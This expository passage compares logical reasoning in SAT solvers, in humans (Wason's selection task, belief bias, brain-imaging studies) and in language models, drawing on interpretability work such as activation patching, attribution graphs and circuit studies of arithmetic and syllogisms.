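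Little has changed for anyone with a formula to solve. The O in the running time leaves a constant unspecified. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that if the constant were 3, the bound would beat trying every arrangement only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables. They also extract the constants from OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, where it guarantees a gain only if the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, is more than a billion digits long. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the type it studies helps with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

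For conflict-driven solvers, the exponential worst case has been proved. Their learned clauses all come from resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for some simple problems every resolution proof is exponentially long. One of these problems is whether eleven letters can go into ten boxes with no two sharing a box. A person sees by counting that they can't. A solver working on the usual clauses for this problem can't use counting, so it reaches the same conclusion much less efficiently, and the number of steps grows exponentially as letters and boxes are added.

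Someone also has to translate the problem into clauses before the search starts. Suppose the translator reverses the second statement and writes "if Bob is not in, Ann is in", which is the clause A ∨ B. Together with clauses 1 and 3, this implies that Bob is in and leaves Cal undecided. The solver would then get the wrong answer about Bob even though it made no mistake. Even a careful translation can lose something. The two conditionals about Ann sound like a contradiction to many people, but as clauses they are compatible and imply that she is out.

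### What follows and what to believe

A person who hears these two conditionals from different colleagues may reasonably suspect that one is wrong. If she has just seen Ann's coat on its hook, she may decide that the first colleague was misinformed and draw no conclusion about Cal. The philosopher Gilbert Harman built a theory of reasoning around this kind of case in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that reasoning is a change in what a person believes or intends, and that logic determines what follows from what but is not enough to determine which change she should make.

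In one of Harman's examples, Mary believes that if she looks in the cupboard she will see a box of Cheerios. She looks, and there is no box. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from inconsistent beliefs. Mary gives up the belief about the cupboard instead of inferring whatever she likes. Harman also pointed out that any belief has endless trivial consequences, as "Ann is out" implies "Ann is out or the moon is green", and that it would be foolish to fill one's mind with them.

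The solver has no such options. If a user adds "Ann is in the office" as a fourth statement, the solver reports that the clauses have no solution, and by the test above both "Cal is in" and "Cal is out" now follow. Some solvers can also identify a small set of conflicting clauses, here the two conditionals and the new statement, but they give no reason to reject one of the three over the others.

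One answer is that a formal solver only computes the consequences of its premises. It has no view to change, and it can't treat an absurd result as a reason to doubt a premise. A person uses its output in her reasoning much as she uses a calculator's output in her accounts.

The other answer is that working out consequences is already reasoning. A student in a logic exam accepts the premises for the exercise, even if they are absurd, and nobody denies that she reasons when she supposes that Ann is in and finds a contradiction. The solver goes through corresponding steps and reaches its conclusion because of the premises. A defender of Harman can reply that the student chose to hold the premises fixed and could still report a misprint. But her ability to do these other things doesn't show that the derivation itself wasn't reasoning.

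Programs can also revise premises to some extent. In a variant called MaxSAT, each statement can carry a weight for how important it is to keep, and the program resolves conflicts by giving up statements with the lowest total weight. If the first conditional had a low weight, the program would drop it and keep the claim that Ann is in the office. Someone still has to supply the weights, though, and judging how far to trust each colleague was the difficult part of the problem. Harman argues convincingly that logic is not a complete theory of reasoning. His argument gives less support to the claim that a system that only derives consequences doesn't reason at all, unless one accepts his definition of reasoning as a change of view.

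### Models that propose and programs that check

Language models and formal programs have complementary strengths, and developers now combine them in two main ways. In one, a model translates an ordinary-language problem into clauses and a solver does the search. The translation can still be wrong, since a model can reverse a conditional as easily as a person can. In the other, the model writes a proof and a checker verifies it. For mathematics, the checker is often Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

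OpenAI used Lean for many of the results it released on 6 October 2026. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026), and readers have to rely on ordinary checking for the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors,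 possibly serious ones.

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the stated assumptions, unless Lean itself has a fault. Lean doesn't check whether that theorem means the same as the English one, or whether the result is new or important. Anthropic acknowledged this gap when it published a Lean-checked proof of a 47-year-old conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

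Later checks have found such gaps. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about the theorem itself. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that OpenAI's Lean-checked result establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof may be correct but doesn't establish the promised result.

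The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis has held up better. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found it on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine it, but wrote that their participation should not count as certification. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper. He hadn't verified the proof himself but considered the hypothesis refuted. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Specialists can follow these proofs and test them against their own understanding of the problem, which they can't do with the Lean check.

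A checker also gives the same result wherever a proof came from. Lean would still accept the OpenAI proof if a mathematician had written it or someone had typed it by chance. Its acceptance is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but not direct evidence of how the model found the proof.

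## How people reach a conclusion

A person's reasoning steps can't be read from source code the way a formal solver's can. Psychologists have tested people on small logic puzzles like the office one for over a century, and they still disagree about how people solve them.

### Four accounts of the office puzzle

Martin Braine and Lance Rips each proposed that people have a mental logic, a set of simple rules that apply to any content. One rule is modus ponens, and another leads from "Ann or Cal is in" and "Ann is not in" to "Cal is in". People apply both with little effort. Reaching "Ann is out" is harder, because someone has to suppose that Ann is in and notice the contradiction. Rips's computer model of reasoning makes a supposition like this only when it is trying to prove a particular conclusion. His theory therefore predicts that more people will solve the puzzle if the question is "Must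 Cal be in?" than if it is "What follows?". It also predicts more errors on longer derivations, because each rule has some chance of failing. The office puzzle takes about four applications, so if each succeeded nine times out of ten, about two people in three would conclude that Cal is in.

Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne think people reason without such rules, by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow. They call the representation of one possibility a mental model. A listener who hears "If Ann is in the office, Bob is in the office" first pictures both of them there, and only makes a mental note that Ann could also be out. The second statement makes the listener picture Ann in and Bob out. The two pictures conflict, and a listener who stops there will think that the premises contradict each other. To solve the puzzle, the listener has to return to the mental note and fill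 in the two possibilities without Ann, one with Bob and one without him. Cal is in the office in both. A listener who finds only one of them will draw an unjustified conclusion about Bob.

The theory's main prediction is that a problem gets harder as people have to hold more possibilities in mind. Take these two statements:

- Ann or Bob is in, but not both.
- Bob or Cal is in, but not both.

Suppose that Ann or Bob is in, but not both, and that Bob or Cal is in, but not both. Then either Bob is in alone, or Ann and Cal are in without him. If "but not both" becomes "or both" in each statement, there are five possibilities. Ann and Cal may be in without Bob, or Bob may be in alone, with Ann, with Cal or with both. Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, has room for only a few such possibilities. Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Walter Schaeken reported in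 1992 that people drew fewer valid conclusions from the "or both" problems.

The same idea explains a very common error. Nearly everyone concludes "Bob is in" from "If Ann is in, Bob is in" and "Ann is in", which takes only the first picture. If the second premise is "Bob is not in", it follows that Ann is not in. This step is called modus tollens, and in many experiments only about half the participants take it. Most of the others answer that nothing follows. The first picture doesn't fit the new premise, so people have to work out the other possibilities to find the only one that fits. But a mental logic explains this result too, since it has no simple rule for modus tollens and has to reach the conclusion by supposing something first. Braine and his colleagues also objected that some problems with many possibilities are easy. If the office puzzle also included "Dora or Eve is in" and "Fay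 or Gus is in", there would be nine times as many possibilities, but few people would find it harder to reach the conclusion about Cal.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater observe that people rarely treat what they hear as certain. In their view, "If Ann is in, Bob is in" means roughly that Bob is probably in, given that Ann is. It then can't be right along with "If Ann is in, Bob is out", because the probabilities that Bob is in and that he is out, given that Ann is in, must add up to one. A sensible listener would trust each statement less and learn little about Ann. If she had thought it 60% likely that Ann was in, and is sure that Ann or Cal is in, she should give Cal a probability of at least 40%. A logician would say she had failed to see that Cal must be in, but Oaksford and Chater consider her answer a reasonable response to conflicting reports.

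A 1989 experiment by Byrne fits this view well. She told one group that if Lisa has an essay to write, she studies late in the library, and that Lisa has an essay to write. About 96% concluded that Lisa studies late in the library. Byrne gave another group the same two statements and a third, that if the library stays open, Lisa studies late there. Only 38% of them drew the conclusion. A formal solver never withdraws a conclusion when given another premise. Byrne explained the result with mental models, arguing that the third statement makes people consider that the library might be closed.

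Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich distinguish two types of process. One is fast and automatic, and produces an answer whether or not the person wants one. The other is slow and depends on working memory. In the office puzzle, the fast answer might be that the first two statements contradict each other. Only someone who distrusts this answer and has the time and mental capacity to keep thinking will reach the answer, Cal. The account predicts that people will do worse under time pressure or while trying to remember a telephone number. It is less specific about what the slow process consists of, which could be rules or mental models, so it doesn't really compete with those theories.

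### The selection task

A famous experiment on human reasoning is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right cards are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. What is behind the 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

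Johnson-Laird and Wason later combined the results of four experiments with 128 participants. Only five, or 4%, chose the right two cards. Fifty-nine chose the cards that correspond to E and 4, and 42 chose only the card that corresponds to E.

Richard Griggs and James Cox got a very different result in 1982. They asked students in Florida to imagine being a police officer who enforces the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The four cards, each showing one person's drink or age, read beer, Coke, 22 and 16. Of the 40 students, 29 (73%) correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of the 40 solved an abstract version.

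Both rules have the form "if p, then q", so a solver would treat them alike. The students did not use the same procedure for both regardless of content. But the task changed too, so familiar content alone does not explain the difference. The students in the police scenario looked for people who were breaking a rule, while Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true. A rule theorist can say that these are different logical problems. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggested that people have special rules for permissions and obligations, and Leda Cosmides suggested that people are good at spotting cheats.

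Oaksford and Chater doubt that choosing E and 4 is a mistake. A doctor who suspects that eating a rare mushroom causes a rash would examine people who ate it and ask people with the rash what they had eaten. Questioning everyone without a rash would waste her time, though logically this corresponds to turning over the 7. If both things in a rule are rare, as they usually are outside the laboratory, looking at cases like the 4 is more informative than looking at cases like the 7. This is a good defence of the habit, but the participants had only four cards in front of them, and turning over the 4 could not show that the rule was false.

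Evans's simpler explanation is that people attend to the cards the rule mentions. When the rule becomes "If a card has a vowel on one side, it does not have a 4 on the other", most people still choose the vowel and the 4, which are now the correct cards. Their success on this version is therefore weak evidence that they reasoned logically.

### Belief against logic

Content helps people reach the right answer in the selection task, but in other tasks it can mislead them. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) showed this with students at Plymouth Polytechnic, who read short passages in the style of newspaper articles. One passage contained the statements "No highly trained dogs are vicious" and "Some police dogs are vicious". The researchers asked whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. It doesn't,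 because every highly trained dog might be a police dog. But the conclusion is true in real life, and most students accepted conclusions of this sort. The statements do imply that some police dogs, the vicious ones, are not highly trained, but people find that harder to believe.

The researchers combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table gives the percentage of answers in which participants accepted that the conclusion followed from the passage.

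| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Both logic and belief affected which conclusions people accepted. In the first experiment, people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises, but they accepted unbelievable ones much more often if the argument was valid. In all three experiments, belief had a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones.

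The bias remained in the third experiment even though Evans and colleagues told the students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically from the passage, so the students had not simply misunderstood the task. It also remained when some participants in the second experiment saw only the two premises, without the passage around them. The researchers chose premises that mean the same when the terms are swapped, as "No dogs are cats" means the same as "No cats are dogs". This ruled out an earlier explanation that people reason correctly but reverse a premise when they read it.

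It is less clear why belief matters more when the argument is invalid. People might accept a conclusion they believe and check the logic only if they don't believe it. But when Evans and colleagues recorded what some students said while they worked, the students turned to the premises only slightly more often when the conclusion was unbelievable, and the difference was too small to explain the result. The researchers thought it more likely that people feel free to follow their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, or that people believed the believable conclusions more strongly than they disbelieved the others.

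Mental logic theory doesn't predict belief bias unless it adds a way for belief to affect the answer. According to mental model theory, people stop looking for further possibilities once they have one that fits a conclusion they like. Validity affected people's answers throughout, so belief bias doesn't show that they can't reason. Language models have a similar bias, and it would be inconsistent to treat it as proof that they merely associate without concluding the same about people.

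### Reasoning and the language areas of the brain

All these experiments used words, but reasoning may not depend on language, even though many people have the impression that they think in words. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that the parts of the brain that process language don't work harder when an inference is harder, and that people who lose their language can still reason logically.

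Fedorenko and colleagues' argument concerns the language network, a set of connected areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond to the meanings and structure of sentences whether a person is listening, reading, speaking or writing. Brain scans show little activity in them during arithmetic, formal logic and other kinds of thinking that don't involve sentences. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems and reason logically. Others, including some people with schizophrenia, speak well but have trouble reasoning. The researchers conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of thought tested so far. So even in people, fluent speech is weak evidence of an ability to reason.

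Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logic more directly in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. They first located each participant's language network by comparing its response to sentences with its response to meaningless strings. The participants then judged short arguments in a scanner. Some needed only modus ponens, and others needed modus tollens, as in "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So it is not large." People were slower and less accurate on the modus tollens arguments, but the language network responded equally to both kinds. It responded strongly to both because the participants had to read them.

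Kean and colleagues also tested two patients with severe aphasia, who couldn't reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The patients saw how one list of numbers turned into another and had to find the rule. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people do. Both did better than most people their age on puzzles where they had to find a missing geometric pattern. This is strong evidence that some complex reasoning survives without much language. It is weaker evidence about deduction, because the patients could not take the test with sentences, and the pattern puzzles, like the number lists, require guessing a rule from examples.

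Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, therefore used magnetic pulses to briefly suppress small areas of the brain in 15 volunteers. When they suppressed part of Broca's area, which is important for grammar, people got worse at judging whether two sentences described the same event, such as one person giving something to another, but not significantly worse at judging whether two statements with "if", "or" and "not" were logically equivalent. Suppressing an area closer to the middle of the frontal lobe seemed to have the opposite effect, but the drop in logical performance was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the idea that logical reasoning is separate from language, but it had too few volunteers to settle the question.

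Other findings count against a clean separation between language and deduction. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks* combines many scanning studies and places the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, among the core regions for deduction. The disagreement may come partly from treating deduction as one step. According to *Seeing inferences*, activity in this region predicts whether people grasp the logical form of the premises, even if they then draw an invalid conclusion. Language areas could thus help people understand "Ann or Cal is in the office" but contribute little to the inference that Cal is in. The disagreement may also arise because the position of language areas varies from person to person, so researchers who pool locations from many brains can easily mistake a neighbouring area for a language area. Kean and colleagues avoided this by locating the language network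 in each person separately.

Some linguists reject the conclusion on theoretical grounds. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. He bases this on aesthetics and on Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, in which the structures of language needn't be the same as the words of English. But anyone who holds that logical inference uses these structures has to explain why the brain areas that process sentence structure don't respond to harder logic.

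The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks language may matter a great deal to human thought even if people can reason without it. In *Language and Thought* (2024), he points out that the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits on a computer, while a fifteen-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. The sentence leaves out the thief's jacket and the colour of the bicycle but keeps what the owner needs to draw conclusions. Rothschild argues that this compression makes it practical to draw inferences about almost any subject and explains why language models reason more widely than AI systems trained without language.

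Rothschild considers his view compatible with the brain evidence, since language could make an inference much easier without being necessary for it. Kean and colleagues also allow that words can help people store intermediate results, as digits and diagrams do. But Rothschild warns against inferring too much about people from language models, which learn from far more text than anyone could read and have none of the abilities that people share with other animals. At most, the models show that language could transform a mind in this way. Scans of adults solving short puzzles don't show whether language transformed their minds as they grew up.

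### More than one way to get to Cal

The recordings from the belief-bias experiments are better evidence that people reason in several ways than the disagreement between the theories is, because one theory could turn out to be right about everyone. Evans and colleagues sorted what the students said by the order in which they mentioned the premises and the conclusion. In about 40% of cases, students talked only about the conclusion. In just under 30% they started with the conclusion and then turned to the premises, and in about a quarter they went from the premises to the conclusion. When a valid conclusion was unbelievable, students who talked only about the conclusion followed their beliefs 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who began with the premises. The researchers acknowledged that what people say about their reasoning is partly rationalisation, but these differences suggest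 that the students' accounts weren't only rationalisation.

The same person could also follow logic on one problem and belief on the next. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Nine of the 16 students who accepted the first conclusion also accepted the second, as did eight of the 16 who rejected the first, so one answer barely helped to predict the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person, and that the students did not divide into logical and illogical groups.

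People also reason differently from one another. In 1995 Marilyn Ford asked people to solve syllogisms with pencil and paper and explain what they were doing. Some drew circles or other shapes to stand for groups of things, while others substituted one term for another, as in algebra. Stanovich and Richard West found that students who solve the abstract selection task tend to have higher scores on college admission tests. How people reason also depends on the kind of problem. In the scans by Kean and colleagues, finding a rule from examples engaged a network that responds to many difficult tasks, but the harder deductions engaged other areas. The two may still have something in common, since *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a group of frontal areas that respond to both.

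One person may reach the conclusion about Cal by supposing that Ann is in, and another by listing who could be in the office. Both are reasoning, so the demand that a language model reason "as humans do" is unclear until someone says which human procedure it should share, or what all human procedures have in common. Boghossian's taking condition might describe what they have in common, but a critic who relied on it would need evidence that people meet the condition and models don't.

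## How a language model reaches a conclusion

Coetzee and colleagues could briefly suppress a small area of a volunteer's brain, but nobody can replace one of a person's thoughts with another and see what she concludes. Researchers can do something close to this with a language model. They can read every number inside the network, change some of them and run the same text again, although finding out what the numbers mean is much harder.

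### Changing the inside of a network

Each layer of a typical model contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads work in parallel, copying information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the tokens' vectors, which carry them to the next layer.

Researchers can study these vectors by training a small program to find information in them, such as to tell from a token's vector whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the program succeeds, the information is there, but as Millière and Buckner point out, the model may not use it. To test whether a model used this information, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased it in 2022, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Their experiment was a causal intervention, in which researchers change an internal state to see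 whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

A common form of causal intervention is activation patching. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used pairs of prompts like this one:

- A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is …
- A is True, B is True, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is …

The first should end in "True" and the second in "False". The researchers run the model on the first prompt and save the vector for one token in one layer. Then they run it on the second prompt, but put the saved vector in place of the one the model computes there. If the answer moves towards "True", that vector carried information on which the answer depends. To measure the movement, Chen and colleagues use the difference

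PD = P(right answer) − P(wrong answer)

where the right answer is the one to the first prompt. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 10% and "False" 90% on the second prompt, so that PD is −0.8. If the saved vector changes these to 70% and 30%, PD rises to 0.4.

Researchers can also ablate parts of a model, which means setting their outputs to zero or to an average value. Removing any parts tends to make a model do worse, so a fair test also removes the same number of parts chosen at random. If the model does worse without the original parts than without the random ones, that suggests it needed them. A circuit is a set of parts that together cause some behaviour.

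### From Dallas to Austin

Completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model could instead have memorised the whole sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

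Single neurons are hard to interpret because most have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of how the active features affected each other. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model say "Austin".

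The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with these features in place of the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

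Memorising the sentence would not explain this result, because the answer depended on an intermediate step that appears nowhere in the text, and it changed in the right way when that step changed. The researchers also found a shortcut that contributes to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. The experiment doesn't establish what kind of step leads from Texas to Austin. It could be a learned pairing, as it may be in a person who memorised the state capitals at school.

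The same method worked on a medical question in which the intermediate step is a diagnosis. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a mild headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model for one more symptom to check. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt doesn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

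These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a person a few hours even when the prompt has only tens of words. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one earlier word instead of another. This is a serious gap for logic problems, where much of the difficulty is finding the relevant premise.

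### Adding 36 and 59

The usual school method for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else when it answers at once, although it describes the school method if someone asks. Two paths run through the network at the same time:

- **Approximate path:** the first number is near 36 and the second is near 60, so the sum is near 92.
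- **Exact path:** the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

One path estimates the sum at about 92, and the other finds that its last digit is 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path would be enough alone, and neither carries a 1. The path that finds the last digit relies on features that work like entries in a table of one-digit sums, which many people also know by heart.

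The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token is the year. If the year before the first volume was 1959, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998, as expected if it finds the year by adding. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the output "9" more likely, but because a multiplication follows, they also contribute to the correct answer, 27.

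Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that Llama 3 and other models rely on a small set of neurons for arithmetic, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes matching answers more likely. One neuron makes tokens like "5", "05" and "005" more likely, and the researchers classified it as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6. Others respond when one of the two numbers lies in a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but enough of them together usually make the right number the most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both a robust algorithm and memorisation.

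Subhash Kantamneni, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argues that models represent numbers on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. Part of the representation of a number *a* grows steadily with *a*, and the rest goes round in circles of different periods T:

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

With a period of 10, the position on the circle depends only on the last digit, so 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the same place as half a turn, the position of 5. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses a similar mechanism to add months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February, all in one forward pass.

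All three descriptions of addition could be partly right, since they concern different models and different levels of detail. A clock with ten positions is one way for a network to compute the last digit, and a neuron that responds to a range of numbers could be part of an approximate path. None of the three descriptions involves a table of complete sums. The word "bag" suggests that the parts are largely unrelated, but the experiment with *Polymer* is evidence against that for Claude, because changing one digit feature changed the year exactly as ordinary addition requires. Still, a procedure that combines rough estimates does not guarantee the right sum, as a calculator would.

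### Logic in small networks trained for it

Some researchers train a small network from scratch on one kind of logic problem, which makes its mechanism easier to analyse. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the value of one variable in short programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = 2, d = b". To find *d*, the network has to trace it to *b*, then to *a*, then to 7, and ignore *c*. The programs had chains of up to four steps, mixed with irrelevant chains.

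At first the network predicted numbers at random. It then learned a shortcut that favoured values from the first lines of the program, and later learned to follow the chains, which let it solve nearly all the programs. This general method built on the early shortcut and did not fully replace it. Wu and colleagues swapped internal states between runs and found that the network uses its vectors as a memory, and that certain attention heads fetch the value or variable it needs next. No one had designed the network to handle variables, so these results contradict the claim that a transformer can only learn surface statistics.

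Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small networks to decide whether one implication follows from five others. For example, A → E follows from K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E. About 469 billion such problems are possible, too many to memorise. A network with two layers and no MLPs learned the task when the training examples included the intermediate steps, which in this case are A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E.

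This small network relies mainly on induction heads, attention heads that complete a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head looks up what came after the first A and copies B. To apply a rule, the network finds the rule that starts with its current letter and copies the letter on the other side of the arrow. This step is pattern completion, and it is also content-independent because it works the same way for any letter. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than Wu's because Maltoni and Ferrara inspected the network's internal states without changing them.

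Without intermediate steps in the training data, the networks failed to learn the task unless the examples happened to contain a statistical shortcut. Intermediate steps in training also helped a six-layer network learn to find the path from the top of a branching tree to a given end point. This network had to do much of the work before writing its first token, so it could not solve the problem one written step at a time. The researchers think the intermediate steps helped by giving the network easier problems to learn from before the harder ones.

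Small networks show what a transformer can learn, but a large general model may solve such problems differently, as Maltoni and Ferrara stress.

### Logic in general models

In a general-purpose model, a mechanism for logic has to work alongside everything else the model has learned. Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas (2025) studied the form "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are …" in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. The obvious continuation is B, because the first premise states that all A are B. The researchers intervened on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found a circuit that suppresses B, the term the two premises share, so that the model can produce C. They found compatible patterns in models from other families.

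The circuit worked with different terms, but when the premises were about real things, other attention heads added general knowledge that could interfere with the conclusion. Evans and colleagues found the same kind of interference in the students who judged arguments about police dogs. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a content-independent mechanism that transfers between problems, but not general rules of logic. The circuit was necessary and sufficient only for the forms of syllogism on which the models reached at least 60% accuracy.

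*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) examined how Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters solve problems in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The problems had two rules and five variables. The study found separate groups of attention heads that find the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and determine the answer. A person explaining the solution to a student would go through fairly similar steps.

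In a much broader study, Chen and colleagues tested four models on 11 logical rules, with 20,000 pairs of prompts for each of two word orders. Some problems took one step, and others required working out an intermediate value first. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were right about 87% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were right only about 64% and 65% of the time, not far above guessing.

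The researchers averaged out the network's activity for one part of the prompt at a time and found a common sequence. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. The sequence stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it was not a by-product of reading from left to right. The late layers drew more on the original facts when problems were harder, and the correlation between difficulty and this effect averaged about 0.45.

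Chen and colleagues then removed attention heads that seemed to have particular functions. In Qwen3-14B, removing the 64 heads most involved in looking up facts reduced PD by 0.74 on average. Removing 64 heads that move information within a part of the prompt reduced it by 0.72, while removing 64 heads with no assigned function raised it slightly, by 0.04. The results were less clear in the other model families. Mistral also did worse when random heads were removed, and in Llama it made almost no difference which kind of specialised head they removed.

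These results are good evidence that Qwen3 looks up the facts a problem mentions and uses them to answer, but much weaker evidence that it applies a rule of logic. The researchers say they don't know what the MLPs do at each stage, and the MLPs may be where the network works out that "¬A or ¬B" is true. The prompts also state the truth values at the start, whereas the office puzzle requires supposing that Ann is in and seeing what follows. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model got both prompts right. These were three quarters of the pairs for Qwen3 but, with the facts first, only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral, so the findings describe how the models succeed and not how they usually behave.

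### What writing the steps adds

All these experiments on general models made the model answer immediately. Letting it write first changes which problems it can solve in principle, as William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). They consider an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have a precision of about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. What it can do depends on how many tokens it may write before answering:

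| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input |
| About log *n* | Little more |
| Proportional to *n* | Among other things, any problem that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states through the input |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary program can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

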